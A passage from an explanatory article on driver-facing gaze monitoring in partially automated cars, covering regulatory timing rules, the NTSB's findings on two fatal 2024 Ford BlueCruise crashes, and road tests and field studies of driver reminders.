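It also matters whether an error persists. Software can reduce errors that vary from frame to frame by averaging the estimates, but averaging doesn't remove a constant offset caused by the shape of the driver's eye. If that offset shifts the estimated gaze from the instrument panel up to the windscreen, the system may make the same mistake every time the driver looks down.

An average can hide a system's failures with certain people as well as at certain moments. In its guidance for manufacturers, Euro NCAP suggests detecting 80% of most kinds of long distraction and 60% of several harder cases, including phone use. It stresses that these figures are not pass marks but averages across people and places. A system that always worked for eight people in ten and never worked for the other two would therefore reach 80%.

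### Why "cannot tell" must be a separate answer

A gaze check that outputs only "looking" or "not looking" must default to one of them when it can't detect the eyes. If it defaults to "looking", someone in dark sunglasses could read a phone without getting a warning. If it defaults to "not looking", it will keep warning an attentive driver whose cap hides their eyes, and that driver may well turn the warnings off, which EU rules allow.

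The system can infer little about attention when it loses sight of the driver's eyes. It may lose them in the same way whether the driver is carefully checking the blind spot before changing lanes or turning round to talk to a child. Filling the gap with a forecast, as Shabani and Farhani did, can be useful for research, but a safety record should not present a guess based on typical behaviour as an observation.

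A third answer is that the car could ask the driver to move a hand or take off their sunglasses, require hands on the wheel, or refuse to start hands-free driving. To do this, the system must detect that its view is poor, and a gaze network does not do so automatically. The networks that Cheng and colleagues tested produced a gaze direction for faces with sunglasses, as they did for any other face. Cañas and colleagues added a separate detector for covered faces, which indicates when the gaze estimate may be unreliable.

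Official rules require only part of this. For the obstructions in the right-hand column of the Euro NCAP table, the car must tell the driver within ten seconds that monitoring has stopped working. It may use sound only once per trip, but it must show a visual message continuously or every ten minutes. However, Euro NCAP counts a system as non-functional only when all of it is unavailable. A system that can no longer track the eyes but still tracks the head counts as degraded, so the rule, read literally, does not require the car to tell the driver.

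The EU rules are less demanding. A car must show a failure warning if something completely blocks the sensor for more than a moment. When the camera works but can't detect enough of the driver's face, the manufacturer may provide either a visual warning or written information. Drivers can learn from the owner's manual that sunglasses may interfere with the system, but not when this is happening.

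The third answer, that the system can't tell, also matters to anyone who later reads the record. Suppose that in one hour a camera records the driver looking at the road for 50 minutes and away from it for one minute, and can't detect the eyes for the other nine. The driver watched the road for between 83% and 98% of the hour. A system with only two answers would have to count the nine minutes as one or the other, and would report either 83% or 98% as a measurement.

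## How do the rules turn gaze into a verdict of attentive or distracted?

A gaze estimate gives the zone a driver is looking at in one moment. A glance at the speedometer isn't distraction, so the software also needs a rule about time. Every such rule has a list of zones that count as attentive, a distraction timer that runs while the driver looks elsewhere, and a reset rule for how long the driver must look back at the road to set the timer to zero. Some rules also limit accumulated short glances, which are repeated looks away that are each under the limit for a single glance. When the driver passes a limit, the car usually gives a warning first, and some cars eventually stop.

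These choices can matter as much as the quality of the camera. If a driver repeatedly looks down for 1.5 seconds and then up for half a second, one published algorithm would class the driver as distracted after about three seconds, and another rule would do so after 13. The system in the Fords that crashed in 2024 would never give a warning.

### Which zones start the timer

Ford's timer runs whenever the driver looks away from the windscreen. EU Regulation 2023/2590, which covers distraction warnings in new cars, is more lenient. It divides the driver's surroundings into three areas and requires timing only for looks into Area 3, which count towards a warning. Area 1 covers the roof and anything more than 55° to either side of straight ahead. Area 2 covers the windscreen and windows, plus a margin of 10° around them. Area 3 is whatever remains more than 30° below the driver's eye level,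 such as the lap, the gear lever and most of the centre console.

A driver can therefore turn to face a passenger for ten seconds without triggering the compulsory warning. Looking at a display high on the dashboard may also go untimed if the display falls within the 10° margin. Manufacturers may extend Area 3 into the other two areas, but they don't have to.

The EU rule concentrates on low places because someone looking into their lap loses sight of more of the road than someone looking sideways. Peripheral vision extends 100° or more to the side but only about 60° upwards, according to the European Commission's *Report on Advanced Driver Distraction Warning systems*, which the consultancy TRL prepared before the rule was written. But peripheral vision is poor at detail, and TRL left open how far to the side a driver can look and still monitor the road safely.

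UN Regulation 171 sets conditions for approving partial automation. In the original version, published on EUR-Lex (the EU's legal database), the manufacturer specifies which areas are relevant to driving and when. Looking at a side mirror could count as attentive during a lane change and as distracted at other times. Looking at the dashboard or instrument panel never counts as attentive.

### Where the two-second limit comes from

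The best-known time limit goes back to a 2006 study by Klauer and others, who recorded people's everyday driving. The European Transport Safety Council's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* reports the study's finding that glances of more than two seconds, for any purpose, at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash compared with normal driving. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), recommends in its guidelines for designers of in-car devices that using a device should not require looking away from the road for more than two seconds at a time.

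TRL's review for the European Commission found that two seconds was the most widely recognised limit for a single glance away from the road, though it also found a recommendation of 1.6 seconds. Both figures come from drivers using a phone or an in-car device. These drivers usually look down, handle something and think about it at the same time, so the figures may not apply to someone looking out of a side window.

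TRL also traced a different threshold to the 2006 study, which is crossed when a driver looks off the road for more than two seconds in total within a six-second window. This threshold is much stricter about repeated glances. Suppose a driver looks away for 1.2 seconds, back for half a second, and away for another 1.2 seconds. No single glance reaches two seconds, but the driver has looked away for 2.4 of the last 2.9 seconds, which crosses the threshold.

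The official rules all require a warning only after the driver has looked away for more than two seconds. At 110 km/h, a car covers 61 metres in two seconds, 107 metres in 3.5 seconds and 153 metres in five. A longer limit spares drivers many warnings about glances they consider harmless, but the warning then comes well after the point where the research found a higher risk.

### What a look back at the road is worth

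Ford's timer reset to zero after a 0.2-second look at the windscreen, according to the NTSB. That is long enough for the eyes to land on the road, but it leaves little time to find a car and work out that it has stopped. The agency judged that even 0.4-second looks were too short for the San Antonio driver to detect the hazard.

A short reset also makes the timer vulnerable to camera errors. At 25 images a second, 0.2 seconds is five images. If the system misclassifies a look at the top of the instrument panel as a look at the windscreen in those five images, the timer resets even though the driver never looked up.

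Under the EU regulation, a processing error or a brief look out of Area 3 and back must not reset the count. The manufacturer decides how long an interruption to tolerate. The regulation requires at least 50 milliseconds, which covers a rapid eye movement, but sets no maximum.

Limits on accumulated glances address the problem more directly. Euro NCAP defines "short distraction" as looking away from the road for a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period. The episode ends when the driver has looked at the road long enough to fully interpret the situation. The NTSB, citing an October 2025 version of the protocol, gives that time as two seconds. The July 2026 version contains no figure, and the accompanying test procedure lets each manufacturer declare its own.

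The choice of reset time can greatly weaken the limit on looking away. With a three-second limit on single glances and a two-second reset, a driver could repeatedly look away for 2.9 seconds and back for two, spending 59% of the time looking away without ever getting a warning. Without the reset, the ten-second limit would restrict looking away to about a third of any 30-second period.

AttenD, an algorithm by the Swedish researchers Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström, avoids an all-or-nothing reset. It keeps a buffer, a running score that stands for the driver's remaining attention to the road. The buffer starts full, at two seconds, and changes as follows:

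- While the driver looks away, the buffer drains by one second per second.
- When the driver looks back, the buffer stays level for 0.1 seconds, to allow for the eyes and mind to readjust, and then refills by one second per second up to the maximum of two.
- When the driver looks at a mirror or the speedometer, the buffer starts to drain only after one second.
- If the buffer reaches zero, the algorithm classes the driver as distracted.

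A single two-second look away from the road empties a full buffer, so AttenD includes the familiar limit. A brief look back restores only part of the buffer, so repeated glances away add up. The equal rates of draining and refilling are a simplification, since a driver may need longer to understand a busy junction than an empty motorway. About two seconds of looking at the road refills the buffer completely, however often the driver looked away in the previous minute.

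### The official rules and Ford's compared

The table gives the main limits, including those that Ford chose for the 2022 Mustang Mach-E.

| Rule | Single look before a warning | Look back that resets the timer | Repeated short looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2023/2590 | 3.5 s at 50 km/h or more; 6 s at 20 km/h or more | Manufacturer decides, but must ignore interruptions of at least 50 ms | No limit required |
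| Euro NCAP, 2026 | 3 to 4 s | Manufacturer declares | 10 s in total within 30 s, or another strategy |
| UN Regulation 171, original version | 5 s above 10 km/h | At least 0.2 s, longer if the situation requires | Manufacturer must address them; no figure |
| Ford BlueCruise, 2022 car | 5 s | 0.2 s | No limit |

The EU rules let the car wait another 1.5 seconds when conditions make monitoring harder, provided the manufacturer has declared that the system can handle those conditions. The limits then become 5 and 7.5 seconds.

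The change of limit at 50 km/h also lets a slightly slower driver travel further while looking down before the car has to warn them. A driver at 49 km/h can look down for six seconds and travel 82 metres, while a driver at 50 km/h can look down for only 3.5 seconds and travel 49 metres.

Turning on partial automation can make the limit more lenient. The EU regulation lets manufacturers switch off its warnings while partial automation is running, if that system has "appropriate" driver monitoring of its own, although the NTSB describes the warnings as covering both manual driving and partial automation. Under the original Regulation 171, a driver on a motorway could then look into their lap for five seconds instead of 3.5, even though the car is steering and the driver has less to keep them engaged. Regulation 171 partly compensates by counting looks at more places and by checking the driver's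 hands. The car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds with their hands off it, or up to ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road.

Regulation 171 also covers moments when the camera can't tell where the driver is looking. Partial automation can start only if the car can monitor the driver. If the car later loses track of the driver's visual attention temporarily, the automation must not steer it out of its lane. The EU distraction rule has no such fallback and counts time only while the system can measure where the driver is looking.

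Both UN rules on distraction are recent. Regulation 171 came into force on 22 September 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a UN working party submitted further amendments to it, including improvements to driver monitoring, for a vote in June 2026. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted Regulation 183, which covers distraction warnings in general, in March 2026 by 35 votes to none. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) reports that vote and describes the proposal as based on the EU regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026) gave 20 October 2026 as the expected date of entry into force.

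### One driver under different rules

Suppose a driver at 110 km/h is reading a phone in their lap, continuously alternating between 1.5 seconds looking at the phone and 0.5 seconds looking at the road. They are looking away three quarters of the time. The next table shows when each rule would first detect the distraction if the camera made no errors and the timer started with the first look down.

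| Rule | First detection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AttenD | 2.9 s | The buffer falls from 2 to 0.5, recovers to 0.9, and runs out 0.9 s into the second look |
| Ten seconds within 30 | 13 s | Six cycles take 12 s and include 9 s of looking away; the seventh look adds the tenth second |
| Ford BlueCruise | Never | The timer returns to zero every time it reaches 1.5 s |
| UN Regulation 171 | Depends on the manufacturer | The looks back exceed the 0.2 s minimum, but the car must have some strategy for repeated glances |
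| EU, tolerance below 0.5 s | Never | Each look back resets the count |
| EU, tolerance of 0.5 s or more, looks back included in the count | 3.5 s | The count runs continuously |
| EU, tolerance of 0.5 s or more, looks back left out | 4.5 s | Two looks down give 3 s; the third adds the last 0.5 s |

The result for Euro NCAP's ten-second rule assumes that half a second is too short to reset the total. In Euro NCAP's tests, the warning may come up to two seconds earlier or later than the manufacturer's declared limit.

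The EU regulation has three possible results because it doesn't cap the tolerance or specify whether time spent looking back counts towards the 3.5 seconds. A manufacturer that chose the minimum tolerance of 50 milliseconds would never warn this driver, while one that chose half a second would warn them almost at once. Between 20 and 50 km/h, where the limit is six seconds, the same choices would produce a warning after 6 seconds, after 7.5 seconds, or not at all.

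Two cars that treat the driver with the phone in opposite ways could get identical results in the official test, because the European Commission designed it to detect single, uninterrupted looks. Before each measurement, the system must judge the test driver attentive for at least 15 seconds. The driver then keeps looking at one place until the warning comes or is at least three seconds overdue.

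Regulation 171 does mention this problem. It suggests that manufacturers could require a longer look at the road after several short looks away, or issue a warning immediately. But it sets no time limit or maximum share of time spent looking away, so a buyer can't tell from a car's approval when it would warn a driver who keeps glancing down.

### What happens if the driver does not respond

Most systems start with a mild warning and move to stronger ones. In Ford's system, a driver looking at the instrument panel first gets a message there, then a chime three seconds later if they still haven't looked up. A driver looking elsewhere gets the message and the chime together. The system then adds a continuous sound and a warning that the driver can feel. Finally, it slows the car to 10 km/h, or to a stop if the lane markings aren't visible.

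Regulation 171 sets a deadline for each step. If a driver looks away and never looks back, the original version requires this sequence:

1. By five seconds, the car asks the driver to look at the road.
2. By eight seconds, it repeats the request more strongly, with a sound or a vibration.
3. By 13 seconds, it tells the driver to take control.
4. By 18 seconds, it begins to bring itself to a safe stop.

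At a steady 110 km/h, the car would travel 550 metres in those 18 seconds. The last step protects people from a driver who has fallen ill or asleep, but it comes too late to avoid a stopped car 150 metres ahead. Euro NCAP offers points for a faster response. A car may class a driver as unresponsive if they don't look back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning, and an emergency function must then take over no later than five seconds after a separate warning begins.

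The EU distraction rule requires a visual warning and either a sound or a vibration. The warning may grow stronger until the driver looks up, but the car doesn't have to slow down.

Escalation has little effect on a driver who glances up at every warning. Under Regulation 171, a look as short as 0.2 seconds can end a request to look at the road, and the driver can then return to the phone. The Williston driver similarly touched the wheel after each message. Regulation 171 requires the car to block partial automation for the rest of the drive after prolonged inattention, but only once the car has begun more than one safe stop, which a driver who responds briefly to each warning never triggers.

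### Missed inattention and false alarms

A shorter time limit catches more inattentive drivers but also produces more warnings for attentive ones. Before the EU regulation, TRL consulted seven carmakers, six suppliers and Euro NCAP for the European Commission. Carmakers reported that systems missed too many inattentive drivers and gave too many false alarms. They worried that false alarms would distract drivers, or lead them to ignore the system or turn it off. Most systems at the time responded only to single long looks away from the road, although TRL thought distracted drivers more commonly switched back and forth between the road and something else.

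Repeated glances away from the road are hard to judge because careful drivers make them too. A driver trying to join a busy motorway lane might look at a mirror for one second and at the road for the next. After 19 seconds, the driver has looked away from the road ahead for ten seconds in total, enough to trigger a warning if the rule treats glances at mirrors the same as glances at phones. To tell careful drivers from distracted ones, a system has to identify the gaze zone correctly, and it may also need other information. Some developers had begun to use the turn signals and the car's surroundings to work out what the driver was trying to do.

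Euro NCAP lets manufacturers treat looks related to driving differently from other looks. It gives no points for warning a driver who looks at a mirror or the instrument panel for a long time. Instead, it rewards cars that prepare for a late reaction by becoming more sensitive to hazards within one second of continuous looking away. The collision warning or automatic braking must then act at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver, which is 4.4 metres of travel at 80 km/h.

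A check can be much more sensitive when its mistakes don't interrupt anyone. The car can change its braking after one second but waits three or four to sound a warning, because the driver doesn't notice the braking change unless a hazard appears.

Official tests don't treat missed distraction and false alarms equally. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to minimise false alarms in real driving, but a system can fail the spot check only by failing to detect a look away from the road. Euro NCAP also has test drivers use each car on public roads and note irrelevant warnings, and it may withhold points if a feature is seriously annoying. It lets cars that offer both warnings and earlier intervention suppress further distraction warnings on a journey once the driver has acknowledged the first one.

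A strict rule can protect fewer people than a lenient one if drivers turn it off. Suppose a system with a strict rule detects 90% of dangerous glances away from the road but 40% of drivers disable it, while a lenient one detects 65% and only 5% disable it. If drivers who disable the system make these glances as often as those who keep it on, the strict system catches 54% of all dangerous glances and the lenient one 62%.

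## How did two drivers pass the gaze check and still crash?

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, eight days apart. Three people died. In both cars, the driver monitoring system rated the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before impact, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. The NTSB investigated the crashes together and found a different weakness in the gaze check in each crash. In San Antonio, Texas, the camera recorded the driver looking mostly at the centre display, but his brief looks at the road kept resetting the distraction timer. The driver in Philadelphia was recorded as looking towards the windscreen, when she was probably looking at a phone held in front of it.

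### San Antonio: short looks at the road

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was travelling along Interstate 10 at about 75 mph, following directions on the car's centre display to a charging station. His car hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in his lane, and the Honda's driver died. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty. The Honda was in view for the last 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds, and a driver ahead had just avoided it with a quick lane change.

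The Ford driver told police at the scene, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." About two weeks later he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The car's monitoring module had saved his gaze zone five times a second for the last five seconds. The distances in the table assume a steady 74.7 mph, the recorded speed at impact.

| Looking at | Duration | Began before impact | Distance to the Honda at that point |
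|---|---|---|---|
| Centre display | 1.4 s | 5.0 s | 550 ft |
| Road | 0.4 s | 3.6 s | 390 ft |
| Centre display | 1.6 s | 3.2 s | 350 ft |
| Road | 0.4 s | 1.6 s | 175 ft |
| Centre display | 1.0 s | 1.2 s | 130 ft |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 20 ft |

The driver looked away from the road for four of the five seconds. The recording starts partway through his first look at the display, so that look may have lasted longer than 1.4 seconds. Ford's timer allows five seconds of looking away and restarts after a 0.2-second look at the road, so these glances were far too short to trigger a warning.

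The look that began 390 feet away was his last chance to stop. With the hard braking that the NTSB assumes elsewhere in its report, a car at this speed needs about 210 feet to stop, which left him roughly 1.7 seconds to react. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that the agency cites, drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard after a short glance inside the car and two seconds after a long one. He also had to work out that the Honda wasn't moving. At night, with little other traffic, the main clue was that the Honda appeared to grow larger, which is hard to judge in 0.4 seconds. By the next look he was too close to stop, although he could still have slowed down or swerved.

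### Would a limit on accumulated glances have caught him?

The system had warned this driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each time, it showed a message and sounded a chime because he had looked away continuously for five seconds, or for eight if he was looking at the instrument panel (Ford's data don't show which). He was therefore already looking away when the Honda came into view, and he kept looking away for about four more seconds. When the second warning came, he was almost 900 feet from the Honda.

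The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It got this range by adding the four seconds in the table to two glances of five to eight seconds each. But the first glance triggered a warning 29 seconds before impact, so most of that glance happened before the last 30 seconds began. Counting only the time within the last 30 seconds gives 10 to 13 seconds, plus any looks away that the car didn't record.

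Even the lower figure meets Euro NCAP's threshold of ten seconds within a 30-second period. He had reached it by the second warning, since two glances of at least five seconds each had ended within 21 seconds of each other, and the total stayed at or above ten seconds until the crash. This assumes that nothing reset the count. A two-second look at the road, the reset time that the NTSB attributes to Euro NCAP, would have done so, and nobody knows where he was looking for most of the time between the warnings.

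A limit on accumulated glances might not have warned him earlier either, because he reached ten seconds at about the moment the car warned him. It could have helped afterwards if the car had kept warning him until he had watched the road for long enough, instead of stopping after a glance at the road, as Ford's system did.

The AttenD algorithm, which drains a two-second buffer while the driver looks away, gives a similar result. Even if the buffer had been full five seconds before impact, it would have run out with 2.3 seconds left, when the Honda was about 250 feet away. A warning then would have given the driver about 0.4 seconds to react before it was too late to stop. Better rules would have classed this driver as distracted, but a warning that late would probably not have prevented the collision on its own.

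### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

At 3:16 am on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was travelling at about 72 mph on Interstate 95, through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Her Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died; one was standing beside the cars and the other was getting out.

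The monitoring system had warned her 26 seconds before the crash for looking away from the road. But for the last five seconds, it placed her gaze on the windscreen in every reading and rated her attentive with high confidence. In San Antonio, its confidence had ranged from medium to high.

The module also saved one picture of her from two seconds before impact. She is sitting upright and facing forward with both eyes open. At the top of the picture, her left hand holds a dark object with a straight lower edge, with her thumb around the side facing her. Most of the object is outside the picture. The NTSB concluded that it was probably a phone resting at the top of the steering wheel, between her eyes and the road.

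The evidence for this is good but incomplete. Phone records show that she wasn't calling or texting at the time, but they wouldn't show whether she was using another app. Investigators never obtained the phone or interviewed her. The gaze readings could have been the same whether she was looking at the phone or past it at the road.

### Recreating her position

Investigators therefore tested whether a driver in her position could look at a phone without the system detecting it. In November 2024, at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, they sat a test driver in a parked Mach-E of the same model year. They adjusted the steering column until the camera's view matched the crash picture, then matched the driver's posture, arm position and distance from the camera to the picture as well. Ford set the monitoring system to run as if BlueCruise were on and connected a screen that showed in real time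 which gaze zone the system assigned.

The driver looked at each target with no phone, with a phone held upright and with a phone held sideways, and said "done" when his eyes were on the target. When the phone was upright, only its bottom was visible to the camera, as in the crash picture.

| Where he looked | No phone | Phone upright | Phone sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two markers just inside the windscreen zone | Windscreen | Windscreen | Windscreen |
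| Two markers just below it | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments for one; switching between zones for the other |
| Top of the steering wheel, or the phone in front of it | Instruments | Windscreen | Windscreen |

The last row shows that the system correctly recorded the driver's eyes as off the road when he looked at the top of the bare steering wheel, but wrongly recorded them as on the road when he looked at a phone held there. The phone stuck up above the wheel, which presumably raised his gaze the few inches needed to reach the windscreen zone.

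The camera on the steering column points at the driver's face, so its view doesn't include the space between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The markers showed that the system estimated gaze direction well enough, but it didn't account for anything between the driver and the windscreen.

The test used one driver, one car and a single reading for each target. The driver was a man three inches taller than the woman in the crash, so his position may not have matched hers exactly. He was also staring at targets on request in a parked car, whereas someone using a phone on the road would keep glancing up. The test shows that this system could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road, but not how often this happens or whether it happened in Philadelphia. The agency accordingly wrote that the system "would have permitted" her to use the phone without a warning.

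### What the 2026 phone tests leave out

Euro NCAP now gives up to five of its 25 driver monitoring points for responding to phone use. Half are for easier cases, such as a phone on the driver's knee or in their lap. To earn the other half, a system must cover several harder positions:

- mounted on the dashboard on the side nearest the driver's door
- held at 9 to 11 o'clock or 1 to 3 o'clock on the steering wheel, just below the view through the windscreen
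- held in front of the instrument panel
- held up in the view through the windscreen, but to the left or right of its central area

In the crash picture, the driver's left hand and right wrist are at about 11 and 1 o'clock, with the object between them, so the phone was probably in the central area that the last test excludes. The NTSB says Ford's system falls short of Euro NCAP's requirements partly because it fails to detect phones at the top of the wheel. That comparison is fair for the positions tested, but a car could earn every phone point and still miss a phone held where this one probably was.

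Euro NCAP's protocol gives no reason for the exclusion. It may reflect the limits of eye tracking, since a driver looking at a phone straight ahead gazes in nearly the same direction as one watching the road. A system could instead detect the phone itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, includes drivers holding a phone-sized object in its tests of partial automation. A camera near the rear-view mirror might see such an object when a camera on the steering column cannot.

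### Two faults that need different repairs

In its press release on the crashes, the NTSB (2026) wrote that Ford's system let glances away from the road go unnoticed. In San Antonio, however, the system did record those glances, and the record fits the driver's account of following the navigation. The fault was in the rule for judging the driver's attention from those measurements. Ford could correct it with a longer reset and a limit on accumulated glances, without changing the camera.

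In Philadelphia, changing the timer would not have helped, because the system registered no look away in the last five seconds before the crash. A three-second limit, a one-second limit or AttenD would all have classed the driver as attentive. The system lacked information about whether anything blocked her view, and more accurate gaze estimation wouldn't supply it.

The two weaknesses can also combine. A driver who alternates between the road and a phone at the top of the wheel would appear to be watching the road the whole time, so a limit on accumulated glances would not count any of the glances at the phone.

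### Alcohol, speed and braking

The gaze check was only one of several things that might have prevented these deaths. The NTSB attributes both crashes to distraction, overreliance on the automation, and other factors, and does not name the gaze check in the probable cause of either.

Alcohol was a major factor in Philadelphia. The NTSB used a hospital test from three and a half hours after the crash to estimate the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired. She had also used cannabis, although investigators couldn't tell how recently. Someone that drunk might have looked straight at the Elantra and reacted too late, with or without a phone. Ford designed its camera system to detect distraction, so it would not have warned her about impairment either.

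Her speed left her less time to react. The curve and slope of the road allowed a clear view of the Elantra from at least 524 feet, which a car covers in about five seconds at 71 mph and nearly eight at the 45 mph limit. She may have had less time than that, because a car ahead of her swerved around the stopped vehicles at the last moment and could have hidden them until then. BlueCruise allowed her speed. The car had an optional function that adjusts cruising speed to the posted limit, but the NTSB inferred that it was off. Even if it had been on, its most permissive setting would have let the car travel at 65 mph.

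In San Antonio, the Ford driver showed no signs of intoxication when police checked him. The driver of the stopped Honda had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the legal limit in Texas, which may explain why the car was there.

The cars' own systems offered little protection at these speeds. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed not to slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because signs and bridges could cause false alarms. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars, but Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect current systems to brake for a stationary vehicle in such conditions. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 out of 5, and the system brakes only at 5. BlueCruise therefore depended entirely on the driver, but its gaze check could not establish that the driver was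 watching.

Starting in September 2029, a US rule will require automatic braking in most new vehicles to avoid stationary vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph, and to at least activate at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that braking from the distance needed to meet the 62 mph requirement could have reduced the speed of a 74 mph impact to about 39 mph. In crash data it cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury is about 76% at the higher speed and below 1% at the lower.

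### The recommendations and Ford's response

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. Recommendation H-26-4 asks NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, to require better driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. Recommendation H-26-5 asks Ford to make the same improvements in its new vehicles. Both call for systems that:

- warn about short glances away that accumulate over a prolonged period
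- distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object, such as a phone, in front of it
- time their warnings to keep looks away from the road as short as possible

The first recommendation addresses the San Antonio crash and the second the Philadelphia crash. Neither sets a numerical limit on looking away or explains how a car should recognise an object in the driver's line of sight. Both cover only new vehicles, so cars already on the road could keep the old rules unless Ford chose to update them. The agency also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that would include designs to keep drivers engaged.

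In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA and Ford to reply within 90 days with the actions they had taken or planned. A Ford spokesperson had already said publicly that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor (Noble, *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*). Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration". NHTSA, which can enforce changes, was still investigating the crashes itself at the time.

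The NTSB found that the monitoring equipment had worked as Ford designed it and that the design let distracted drivers pass, so Ford's statement about defects doesn't answer the criticism. One driver showed no signs of intoxication, so alcohol doesn't explain how that driver could look away for four of the last five seconds and still count as attentive.

Ford has changed one feature that the NTSB criticised. The crashed cars ran BlueCruise 1.0, which drivers could use with automatic emergency braking switched off. According to Noble, version 1.4 and later require it to be on. That closes a gap in the car's protection but doesn't change how the car monitors the driver's attention, and automatic emergency braking was already on in both crashes. BlueCruise is widely used, and its drivers passed one billion hands-free miles in the autumn of 2026, according to Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving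 Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*.

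## Do camera checks keep drivers attentive in everyday use?

In road tests, cars with a driver-facing camera gave a warning within seconds when drivers looked away from the road for a long time, while cars that relied on steering-wheel sensors took nearly a minute on average. These tests didn't measure whether the equipment makes ordinary drivers more attentive. The most detailed field studies of drivers used cars without gaze checks, and nobody has yet measured whether gaze checks reduce crashes under partial automation.

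### Staged distraction on a real road

AAA, the US motoring organisation, tested four cars on a Californian toll road. The Cadillac Escalade and Subaru Forester had infrared cameras aimed at the driver, while the Hyundai Santa Fe and Tesla Model 3 monitored only the steering wheel. Four researchers took turns driving each car at 63 mph with partial automation on and their hands off the wheel, while a colleague watched the road from the passenger seat. The driver spent ten minutes facing forward but looking down at the bottom of the steering wheel, and another ten with head and eyes turned towards the lower centre console. After each warning, the driver looked at the road and held the wheel for about five seconds before looking away again.

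In AAA's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), the cars with cameras warned drivers after five to eight seconds on average, about 50 seconds sooner than the other two, a Tesla and a Hyundai. The Tesla consistently took 37 to 39 seconds, while the Hyundai took anywhere from under 20 seconds to about two minutes. Darkness made no notable difference. The Subaru, one of the cars with cameras, warned drivers about four seconds sooner when they turned their heads (owl movements) than when they moved only their eyes (lizard movements).

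AAA also calculated that drivers were engaged for about five times as much of the time with cameras as without. But the testers were following instructions to look up for five seconds after every warning, so a car that warned more often automatically scored higher. A real driver might look up for half a second. The warnings also had no lasting consequence. In the cars with cameras, testers received dozens within ten minutes, and the automation kept running. When the testers deliberately tried to avoid warnings, the average time between them rose to 135 seconds with a camera and 339 seconds without.

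The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) later tested a wider range of equipment. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rates one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. To test the monitoring, engineers covered the camera lens, hid the driver's face, looked down, took their hands off the wheel and, in hands-free systems, held a phone-sized foam block. No system responded correctly every time. BMW's system did not react to a covered lens or face, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-monitoring camera.

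IIHS also scored safeguards other than monitoring, such as whether the automation works with the seat belt unfastened, so a system with good monitoring could still get a poor rating. The Ford Mustang Mach-E got a poor rating although its BlueCruise system came very close to meeting all the monitoring requirements and met every requirement for reminders. The reminder requirements call for two kinds of warning within ten seconds, then a third kind or a slowdown within 20 seconds. IIHS published these results nine days after the second fatal BlueCruise crash. Like the EU test, these requirements cover a driver who keeps looking away but not one who repeatedly glances up.

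The ratings apply only to the models and software that IIHS tested. The institute plans to include driver attention monitoring in the criteria for its safety awards, according to Kelley Blue Book's *45 vehicles win top IIHS safety award*. Tesla may be preparing to use its cabin camera to check drivers' identity as well, which would not show whether they are paying attention. Jadhav (2026), in *Tesla app code shows cabin camera identity check for FSD*, describes code for a feature that could block Full Self-Driving, one of the systems IIHS rated, if the person in the driver's seat does not match an approved profile.

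### What drivers learned from the reminders

Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation, to see how they responded to reminders over time. The car had a cabin camera, but Autopilot monitored only steering torque. Its reminders escalated much like those in the Williston car, but the final step locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

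In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) report 3,786 first reminders that did not escalate in 12,161 miles of driving on Autopilot, or one every 3.2 miles. The NTSB cites this rate from the version published in 2025. Another 72 reminders escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

Between the first and fourth weeks, first reminders rose 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while escalated warnings fell 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the wheel and how to stop a reminder before it escalated. By the fourth week, they were also taking their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

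The drivers complied with the reminders, but there is little sign that they watched the road more afterwards. They looked at the road, windows or mirrors for 77% of the ten seconds before a first reminder and 74% of the ten seconds after it. While the reminder was showing, the figure fell to 56%, because many drivers looked at the centre display, where the message appeared. In about half of the cases, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect.

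In the periods around the reminders, the share of time drivers spent on things unrelated to driving, such as using a phone or eating, also rose by nine percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. Time spent looking down or over the shoulder rose by nine points too, but time spent looking at the centre display fell by eight, so the total time spent looking away from the road may have changed little.

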